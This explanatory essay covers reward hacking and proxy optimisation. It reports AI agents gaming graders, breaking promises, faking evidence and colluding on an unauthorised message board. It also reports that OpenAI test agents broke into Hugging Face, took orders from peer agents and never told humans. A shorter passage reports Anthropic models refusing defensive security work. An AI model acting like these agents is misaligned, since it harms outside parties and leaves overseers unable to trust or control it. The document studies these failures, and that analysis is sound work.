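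The instructions in BAITBENCH also told agents only to get the lowest error. Without the warning, an agent that uses a column naming the machine is arguably doing what a statistician would do with that request. The 57.1 per cent is therefore a sound measure of how often agents submitted work that would fail on fresh data, but not of how often they knowingly cheated. The evidence on whether they knew is mixed. A further check found that most of the agents named the shortcut or doubted it in the large majority of flagged runs. But DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9 per cent of its flagged runs and explicitly questioned its validity in 1.1 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 per cent.

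The averages also depend on the mix of tasks and on how much work the models do. Leaving out the coin flips raises BAITBENCH's figure to 77.5 per cent. Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest rate (20.8 per cent), recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8 per cent.

The two benchmarks have no model in common, and the companies rank differently from study to study. Claude models had the lowest rates in the eight settings of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues and in Thaman's tasks, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest in BAITBENCH, at 76.1 per cent. Newer versions may be worse, or different tasks may bring out different habits. A buyer who relied on any one of these rankings would be choosing on the basis of the tasks as much as the model.

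The three studies do not measure how often models cheat in ordinary work, because the researchers designed their tasks to tempt models to cheat. Rogero cites a review of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce, which found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work, and that nearly 2 per cent of the cases were flagrant or highly consequential. The three studies also do not settle whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, but calls the evidence mixed. Two comparisons mostly found more reward hacking in more capable models, and another found less.

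### Does training teach a model to favour its grader?

After a vast number of graded attempts, a model might learn a strategy more general than any single trick, which is to work out what the grader will reward and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. It differs from reward hacking because a model can skip difficult tests out of narrow habit without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeker will behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour will be rewarded.

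That makes it hard to detect. When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the user behaves the same way as one that serves the grader, just as honest and mercenary rat-catchers did in the first week of the Hanoi bounty. So researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, set out to tell the two kinds of model apart.

They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one way of writing a piece of code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both ways work equally well, so the model had no other strong reason to switch. The measure is

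gap = (rate of the style when the grader prefers it and users do not) − (rate when users prefer it and the grader does not).

If the first copy uses the style in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. The documents always describe the grader and users as disagreeing. If they had described only the grader, a model might have adopted the style because it inferred that users would like it too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would also have been unreliable, because models sometimes recognise such a statement as a test.

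The researchers applied this to four snapshots from a capability-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots, whether the researchers compared the grader with the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when they compared those three with each other, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

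Another task required a model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it could finish the work only by breaking the promise. The late snapshot broke it 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, and 9 per cent of the time when they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the work finished. The early snapshot broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time. The late snapshot had broken the promise about as often as 87 per cent before it learned from any of the documents, so they had not taught it to deceive. It kept the promise far more often once it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, in which a model can succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator, also showed a larger gap between the two sets of documents for the late snapshot than for the early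 one.

As reinforcement learning went on in this training run, the model increasingly favored its grader over the people it was supposed to serve. There are good reasons not to generalize much from this finding, which comes from one run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the rise was small or uncertain. The researchers also had to adjust their documents a good deal before the method worked reliably.

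Their checks on the method are reassuring but incomplete. They built three models, one to favour users, one to favour the grader and one to favour OpenAI's leadership, and on simple tasks the measure identified the right loyalty each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the model built to favour users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. In a stronger test, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained to reward hack. The average gap was 86 points for one, compared with 33 in the original model, and 15 for the other, compared with 2. Documents about the grader may have been more persuasive than the others, but that would affect early and late snapshots alike, so it cannot easily explain a rise between them.

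The finding resembles CoinRun, with the grader in place of the right-hand end of the level. The remedy in CoinRun was to move the coin away from the end in a few training levels, but an equivalent is much harder here because the grader assigns the reward. A model that follows the grader scores the same as one that follows the designers' intentions when the two agree, and higher when they differ, so training never favours the model that does what the designers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore fear that punishing bad behaviour may only teach a grader-following model which behaviour the grader checks.

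Rogero describes a partial remedy from work at Anthropic, *inoculation prompting*, which changes the instructions but not the grader. Developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed. A model that exploits it is then following its instructions, so training no longer rewards the model for disobeying them. The method has known gaps, and nobody understands well why it works.

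Højmark and colleagues want companies to measure reward-seeking throughout training instead of waiting for the finished model. They are not sure how long their method will work, since a more capable model might detect that someone had planted its beliefs about the grader and adjust its behavior.

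## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

The shortcuts in those experiments did not harm outsiders. In July 2026, however, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent a separate hacking exercise in a closed environment and had not asked any of them to touch another company's computers. Most of the attackers seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI's software would mark the exercise.

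The agents could work unattended for days. They wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and investigators have published some of it, which provides unusually direct evidence of what the agents were trying to do. Saying that an agent "believed" something means only that its written reasoning treated it as true and its actions were consistent with that.

### What OpenAI wanted to learn

Before releasing its models, OpenAI tests how well they can hack, to decide which safeguards they need. One of its tests is ExploitGym, a published set of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a target program and a description of one vulnerability in it. The agent has to turn that vulnerability into a working attack and bring back a "flag", an arbitrary piece of data that proves it got in.

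The instructions clearly told agents to use only the named vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers carried out with one from Redwood Research. But OpenAI's grader checked only whether the flag was correct, so the flag was a proxy for the skill that OpenAI wanted to measure.

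OpenAI also ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters that normally stop them from pursuing dangerous hacking, in order to measure the limit of their abilities. This makes sense, since testing a model that refuses to hack shows little about how well it could, but it left the test most likely to produce an attack with the least protection against one.

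Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the named vulnerability. The two figures may count different things, but if both are roughly right, OpenAI's models had probably passed some impossible tasks without using the named vulnerability, which a grader that checks only the flag would allow.

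An agent given an impossible task could not succeed honestly. If it reported that the task was impossible, it would have no flag to submit and would fail, just as an agent that was bad at hacking would.

### The message board

From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. About 95 per cent of those that later attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration and never planned to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

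On 8 July, after hours of work, an agent concluded that the vulnerability in its task could not yield the flag. It had noticed other agents using the same internal software service, so it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the message and written over a thousand of their own. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

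OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on this board were among the 198 that no model had solved. If agents had been equally likely to discuss any task, the share would have been about 22 per cent. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning, so the most persistent agents with the least chance of success were the most likely to join.

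In the first hours, most of the messages were about proper solutions, although the agents were not supposed to work together. METR found that by 10 July most were about ways to deceive the grader.

### A check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking its target. Most agents got the right answer this way, according to OpenAI, and could have passed by submitting it.

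They did not, because some of them had read the paper describing ExploitGym. In the published version of the test, an agent must use the named vulnerability to get the flag. One agent warned the others on the board that capturing the flag was "necessary not sufficient". The agents concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had seen the flag too early. They called such agents "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look.

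OpenAI's own version of the grader made no such check. The table compares what the agents expected with what would have happened.

| What the agent submits | Result it expected | Result from OpenAI's grader | What OpenAI would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report that the task is impossible | Fail | Fail | The truth, if anyone read the report |
| The correct flag, found by the shortcut | Fail | Pass | Wrongly, that the agent can break into the target |
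| The correct flag, with faked evidence of a proper attack | Pass, if the fake worked | Pass | Wrongly, that the agent can break into the target |

So the agents set out to fake the evidence. They formed teams to swap targets for easier ones, interfere with the grading and alter the records of their own work. They also wanted to know exactly how the grader worked, and hoped that Hugging Face held records of other models' attempts at the same kind of test. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day agents found a way into the company's systems, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours beforehand took part.

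The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took production credentials and some private data, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest.

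OpenAI says none of this improved the agents' scores. This follows from its grading, since an agent that already had the right flag could not score higher. METR did not examine what the agents eventually submitted, and thinks many never got the chance to submit anything.

The agents wrongly believed that there was a check, which was reasonable because both their instructions and the published paper pointed to one. A working check would therefore have given them the same reason to attack Hugging Face. If they had known that there was no check, they would probably have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, and OpenAI would have received a greatly inflated estimate of its models' hacking skill.

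OpenAI's and METR's investigations differ somewhat on what the agents wanted. In July OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution", and in August it still called looking up solutions a primary driver. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand the grader. It used software to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The software labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When allowed only one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60 as interested in the grader and about 30 as interested in solutions or records. METR had no time to check these labels, and the motives overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt could contain both an answer and clues to the grading. METR's reading fits better with the fact that so many agents already had the flag.

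### What the agents wrote about the attack

The reasoning published in August shows that many of the models considered their work cheating, though Forlini had thought in July that they might not have. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that attacking an outside company's systems went beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task, but to save time it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts (full records of agents' work) for this.

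Ethical doubts rarely stopped the agents but did affect some of their choices. One agent avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines while it went on using stolen credentials. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that the intruder ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations. In another case, an agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. A second agent, which had found the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, vetoed the email as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system.

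A few agents refused altogether, but the rest carried on. METR describes one that recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay away from it. OpenAI quotes others, including one that wrote, "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not."

No agent told a human. METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided that reporting was not their job. Others saw no way to do it, like the one that wrote, "We can notify? No user." Reporting was difficult because no person was on the other end of these runs, but METR notes that the agents did not look for a way to do it. Any of them could probably have stopped work and explained why in its final answer.

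### How agents took on one another's goals

On the second day, an agent with an unusually large budget joined the board. The agent that had started the board happened to have the same task and handed over its notes. The new agent divided the work of deceiving the grader into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

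Agents also treated messages on the board as permission to act. OpenAI describes one that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but paused because its instructions covered only the exercise. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent's reasoning changed at once: "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Nobody on the board had authority to give permission, so the agent had in effect replaced its principal with an unknown agent facing the same problem.

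Some agents gave up their own chances to help the others. Certain experiments on the targets or the grader were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so agents recruiting for these experiments looked for others that had little budget left or were already "poisoned". One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word because the result would help hundreds. The first agent weighed fairness against what it called a gut feeling, and wrote that it would honour the commitment. METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

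These sacrifices are weaker evidence of generosity than they seem. A poisoned agent believed it would fail whatever it did, so it had almost nothing to lose from an experiment that wrecked its task. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one wrote. But agents with good prospects and large budgets also shared discoveries that did not help their own tasks, and METR saw hardly any agents that took from the board without contributing. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in collaboration might explain this. METR could not investigate because the question was outside its remit.

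### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns of behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. To find out where these patterns came from, it ran monitoring software over the written reasoning from the main model's earlier training.

It found cases in which training had rewarded the kind of conduct that caused the incident. One agent, required to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. It had first considered whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the model.

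The communication has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an approved tool. On 12 May an agent in training that needed a file it could not reach left a note for others in the same internal software service, and other agents soon began leaving notes. According to OpenAI's technical report, unauthorised communication was rare and its overall rate hardly changed during the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the models had generalised from communicating through the approved tool to communicating in situations where they did not have it. If so, this is a case of goal misgeneralization, like the CoinRun program that learned to run to the right.

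This evidence makes training a likely cause, but it has gaps. OpenAI improved its monitoring software after learning what had gone wrong, and the published graphs cover a single run. OpenAI has not compared the model with one trained the same way but without those rewards. No outsider has checked the analysis, though OpenAI has little to gain by blaming its own training.

OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of events, but the report's own timeline makes that hard to accept. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents doing the same during an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, investigators found that someone had taken control of it. They rebuilt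 it, which erased the first message board. The leaders handling the response did not understand what the messages between agents meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. The software it uses to monitor models' reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is plausible, because the agents were not subtle. But people who received the 27 June alert had let the run continue, so earlier detection would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

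OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from a test that OpenAI designed after the event. Forlini reports that safeguards also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face first turned to Anthropic's models to fight the intrusion, but switched to an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai because Anthropic's models refused much of the work on safety grounds.

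### How independent was the outside investigation?

A few days after OpenAI admitted its part in the incident, METR published a proposal for investigating such cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators, ideally independent researchers, to establish what motives lay behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

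The investigation by METR and Redwood Research covered only the first half of METR's proposal. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, on topics such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and collaboration. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI also set the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives them as 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of the material it saw was from 7 July or later. Both ranges leave out the first notes in May and the days up to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

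Within those limits, the investigators had good evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and worked from transcripts that they think cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. OpenAI first gave them a smaller selection, which it later estimated contained only about 30 per cent of the activity related to the attack. It supplied the fuller set after they pointed out the gap.

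They could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away. OpenAI could also remove any unpublished information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its text says so. There was also a small risk that the agents had altered the evidence. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries, though all the ones METR found were obvious small tests.

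The most awkward limitation was that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the transcripts, because most were extremely long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers. The model missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless label, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no instance of the model lying but could not rule it out.

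Critics said the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the questions, could redact the text, supplied the computing and could decline to invite the same people next time. METR says it took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It admits that its worry about discouraging companies from letting outsiders in affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

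That admission supports the critics' point about the relationship, but it does less to undermine the findings, several of which embarrassed OpenAI. METR corrected OpenAI's first explanation of what the agents were after, and reported that almost every agent active on the board had joined in. The more serious problem is that the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, and the only available account of that comes from OpenAI, which trained the models.

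### What OpenAI paused and changed

OpenAI described the incident as a "warning shot". It stopped its ExploitGym runs and, by 23 July, had shut down all work that used the family of models behind most of the attack. It locked away the main model. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it tested the security of its research systems. When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, some research was slowly resuming, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

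OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The rule depends on the monitoring software, however. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

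OpenAI is also changing what it rewards. It is training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them, and to keep to their original task when they find exposed credentials or meet persuasive peer agents. More of its graders will judge how a model completed a task, not only whether it did, and will reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

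An agent with an impossible task would then have an incentive to say so, which none of the agents on the board had. But a model could learn to call difficult tasks impossible. To prevent that, the grader has to know which tasks are impossible, and even ExploitGym's developers could give only an estimate.

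## Why delegated goals go astray: models from economics and mathematics

OpenAI often does not know which tasks are impossible, so it cannot easily reward a model for admitting that one is. Economists have studied such problems for more than half a century. In their models, the trouble comes more from what the principal cannot see than from the agent having different aims. Computer scientists and philosophers have since worked out what happens when someone maximizes an incomplete measure.

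### Why conflicting aims are not enough

Suppose a homeowner wants two coats of paint on her fence, but the painter would rather stop after one and would want at least £30 extra to paint the second. If the owner can see the work, she can offer him £31 for the second coat, and he will paint it. She pays more because he is reluctant, but she still gets the fence she wanted. Laffont and Martimort (2001) make the general point in *The Theory of Incentives I* that an agent with different aims but no private information causes no difficulty, because the principal can write a contract that controls everything the agent does.

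Private information also does limited harm if the aims agree. The theory of teams, an older branch of economics, dealt with people who share a goal but know different things, so their only problem is how to pass information on. The Prussian general Kameke was in roughly this position at Spicheren in 1870. He wanted the campaign to succeed as much as Moltke did, but he mistook an army corps for a rearguard.

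An incentive problem requires both conflicting goals and a gap in information. Laffont and Martimort distinguish three such gaps. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does. With hidden knowledge, the agent knows something relevant beforehand that the principal does not, as a builder may know how difficult a job will be. In the third case, both parties know that the work was poor, but neither could prove it to a court. Such gaps are hard to avoid because people usually delegate to someone who knows more than they do.

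The result also depends on enforcement. Laffont and Martimort assume a fair court that will impose penalties, so conflicting aims are harmless only if the principal can act on what it sees. The Japanese cabinet knew within a day roughly what the Kwantung Army had done in September 1931, but it could not punish anyone.

### Paying for results

A principal who cannot watch the work can pay for its result. A taxi owner cannot see how hard a driver looks for passengers, but he can rent out the cab for a fixed daily fee and let the driver keep the fares. The driver then gains the full value of every extra trip. According to Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), an arrangement like this solves the problem completely if the agent does not mind risk.

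Most agents do mind it, because on a quiet day the driver may earn less than the fee. In Holmström's simplest model, the principal pays a fixed wage plus a share of the measured result, and the best share is

share = 1 / (1 + *r* × *σ*² × *c*).

Here *r* is how much the agent dislikes risk, *σ*² is how much luck affects the measure, and *c* is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. If all three equal 1, the best share is a half. If luck matters four times as much, the best share falls to a fifth. The principal accepts less effort because a bigger share would expose the agent to more luck, and the agent would want compensation for that.

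How a payment varies with results matters as well as its size. A salesman who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target has a reason to delay orders once he has reached it, or sees that he can't, to get a head start on the next month. Paying the same amount for every sale removes that reason. The four-hour limit in English emergency departments was a similar threshold, and staff responded by concentrating on patients who were about to reach it.

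Holmström also showed that a second measure helps only if it adds information about what the agent did. A household can make burglary less likely by fitting better locks, but the locks don't affect how much burglars take once they are inside. The size of a loss is therefore no evidence about the locks, so an insurer should make the household pay a fixed amount of any loss and cover the rest, however large. In Vietnam, the count of captured weapons added information to the body count because weapons were harder to invent than bodies.

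### When one task is easy to measure and another is not

Most jobs include several tasks. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modeled how pay affects the way an agent divides time among those tasks.

An agent is content to work 8 hours a day for a fixed wage. Working *t* hours instead imposes a burden of (*t* − 8)²/2 on the agent, so each extra hour is more burdensome than the last. The agent divides the day between two tasks, and the principal can measure the hours spent on only one. The value of the day's work is the measured hours multiplied by the unmeasured hours, so neither task is worth anything without the other.

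On a fixed wage, the agent does not mind how the 8 hours are split and follows the principal's request. Four hours on each task produce a value of 4 × 4 = 16. If the principal then offers a bonus of 2 for each hour on the measured task, the agent adds hours until the burden of another hour matches the bonus, which happens at 10 hours. All 10 go to the measured task, since an hour on the other earns nothing. The value is 10 × 0 = 0, and the principal owes a bonus of 20. A bonus of 0.01 would also reduce the value to 0, because the agent would still earn more by spending every hour on the measured task.

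If the principal could measure both tasks and paid 2 an hour for each, the agent would still work 10 hours and have no reason to prefer either task. Five hours on each would be worth 25. The bonus did harm only because it covered just one task. Holmström and Milgrom proved that when the second task can't be measured at all, a fixed wage beats any bonus, even if the measure of the first task is perfectly accurate and the agent does not mind risk.

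The proof rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that the unmeasured task is essential. If the value were just the total number of hours, a bonus of 1 would bring nine hours instead of eight, at a cost to the agent of half a unit, and both principal and agent could be better off. The second is that each hour spent on one task takes an hour from the other. Some tasks help each other. If teaching children to read well makes it easier to teach them to think critically, a bonus for reading scores does less harm and may do good.

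Schools were among Holmström and Milgrom's main examples. Critics of paying teachers by test results feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, and the model shows formally why they might. Measurable tasks also tempt people to cheat. An investigation in Atlanta found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers.

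Holmström treats cheating as a second task that raises the measure but is worth nothing to the principal. Suppose that one unit of real work and one unit of faking each add 1 to the measure, and that *e* units of either cost the agent *e*²/2. With a bonus of 1, the agent does one unit of each. The real work is worth 1 and the total effort costs 1, so the net gain is zero. With a bonus of 0.5, the agent does half a unit of each. The real work is worth 0.5 and the effort costs 0.25, so the net gain is 0.25, the most any bonus can achieve. If faking costs four times as much, perhaps because auditors make it riskier, the best bonus rises to 0.8 and the net gain to 0.4. Besides catching cheats, auditing therefore makes it worthwhile for the principal to pay more for performance.

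Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests two remedies besides a lower bonus. An employer can put the measurable tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another job with a fixed wage. It can also restrict the other things an employee may do in working hours, a restriction that matters most where the work is hard to measure.

The model fits some facts that simpler theories did not explain. Home-renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays are common and commercial building contracts often include one. Holmström and Milgrom attribute this to the quality of a one-off job being hard to check. Electronics firms tended to use their own salespeople, rather than independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. But other explanations are possible. Holmström and Milgrom point out that homeowners often change the design halfway through,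 which would make a deadline meaningless.

### The gaps in every contract

The models so far assume that the principal knows which tasks matter, but usually nobody can list them all. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but neither side intends that the farmer must deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

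Economists call such contracts *incomplete*, and they think nearly all contracts are. The parties cannot foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time. Some conditions are too vague to state or too hard to prove in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems leave gaps in rewards for much the same reasons, and that a reward that omits something important is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

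People cope with incomplete contracts far better than this would suggest. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A removal worker paid by the box will walk round the vase, though the contract does not mention it, because the worker knows that a court might award damages, that employers would hear about the breakage, and that breaking things is shameful. Law and custom supply the terms missing from the contract, and both parties can rely on them in advance.

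Programming a list of customs into the robot would not be enough, because customs depend on the situation. If the boxes hold equipment for injured patients, the worker should perhaps let the vase break. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict whether a community would condemn an action and, if so, count that against taking it.

Learning human customs and following them are separate abilities, and the second now looks harder. When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, programs trained by reward had learned nothing about customs. Language models have since learned a great deal about them from text. Yet many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote that they had no permission to do so, and most of those carried on.

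Custom does not always fill the gap for people either, because implied terms depend on both sides accepting the same rules or fearing the same court. French officials in Hanoi would no doubt have said that their bounty was not meant for rat breeders, but the farmers were not bound by the officials' idea of fair dealing.

### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to work out how much damage an incomplete reward can do. In the model, a principal values several features of the world, such as a website's advertising revenue and its users' well-being. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited. A program's reward covers only some of these features, and the program keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

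They proved that if the program settles on a final state, every feature the reward omits is at its minimum. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the program could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature that the reward covers, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

Their example is a program that ranks posts on a site. The site's designers care about revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, so the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two cannot fall below 0, the program ends with about 7.1 of each rewarded feature and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.

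Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the omitted features to their minimum is not necessarily bad, so they added a second theorem about when it must be. Its main condition, called *compactness*, is roughly that nobody can push any feature without limit in either direction while staying within the resources and keeping the true value above a given level. If this holds, and some omitted feature can fall far enough, then pursuing any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value below any level one chooses.

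The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the mathematics but argues that compactness is the wrong test for whether a proxy does harm. His example has two features, *x* and *y*, neither of which can fall below 0. The resources allow any state in which

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

so each further unit of a feature uses twice as much as the one before. The true value is *x* + *y*, and the best state has about 3.32 of each, worth 6.64. The reward covers only *x*.

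Suppose the world starts at *x* = 3 and *y* = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources. A program that uses the remaining 4 before it changes *y* would take the following path.

| *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the true value rises with the reward, so anyone checking would be satisfied. In the last step, the program gives up one unit of *y* to gain 0.08 of *x*. The reward has risen throughout, but the principal has lost 1.75.

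If the world starts at *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, the program ends in the same place, but the true value has risen from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot be what separates harm from benefit. It is also too strict, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still do harm in a world like that. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did say that an omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, so Neth's first objection is to the lesson people draw from the theorem rather than to the theorem itself.

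Neth proposes two other conditions. The weaker, *Minimal Balance*, holds when at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in the best possible state. A program that maximises the reward will then miss that state. The stronger, *Actual Balance*, holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the reward will then leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. In Neth's example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3), since no state with *y* = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but not from (2, 2).

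The same reward can therefore help a principal whose affairs are in a bad state and hurt one whose affairs are in a good state. English hospitals in 2002 were arguably closer to the bad state. Even so, the gain from (2, 2) is only 0.25 out of a possible 2.64. Being able to measure the true value and maximise that instead would be worth about 2.4 to the principal (6.64 − 4.25).

Both sets of results describe where the process ends but not how long it takes. They also assume a program that can alter everything and never stops looking for improvements. People rarely behave like that. Hospital managers under pressure over waiting times, for example, still treated other patients. The review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) by NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, also records a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. The theorems are a better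 guide to the direction in which strong pressure pushes than to what will happen in any particular case.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it to control events. The better-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is stronger, since Goodhart described only a tendency.

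David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four ways in which this can happen in a 2018 paper that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite.

| Kind | How the measure and the aim come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly luck. | The candidate with the best exam result usually does a little less well next time. |
| Extremal | The measure follows the aim over the usual range, and someone goes beyond it. | People who walk more are often healthier, but walking day and night would injure anyone. |
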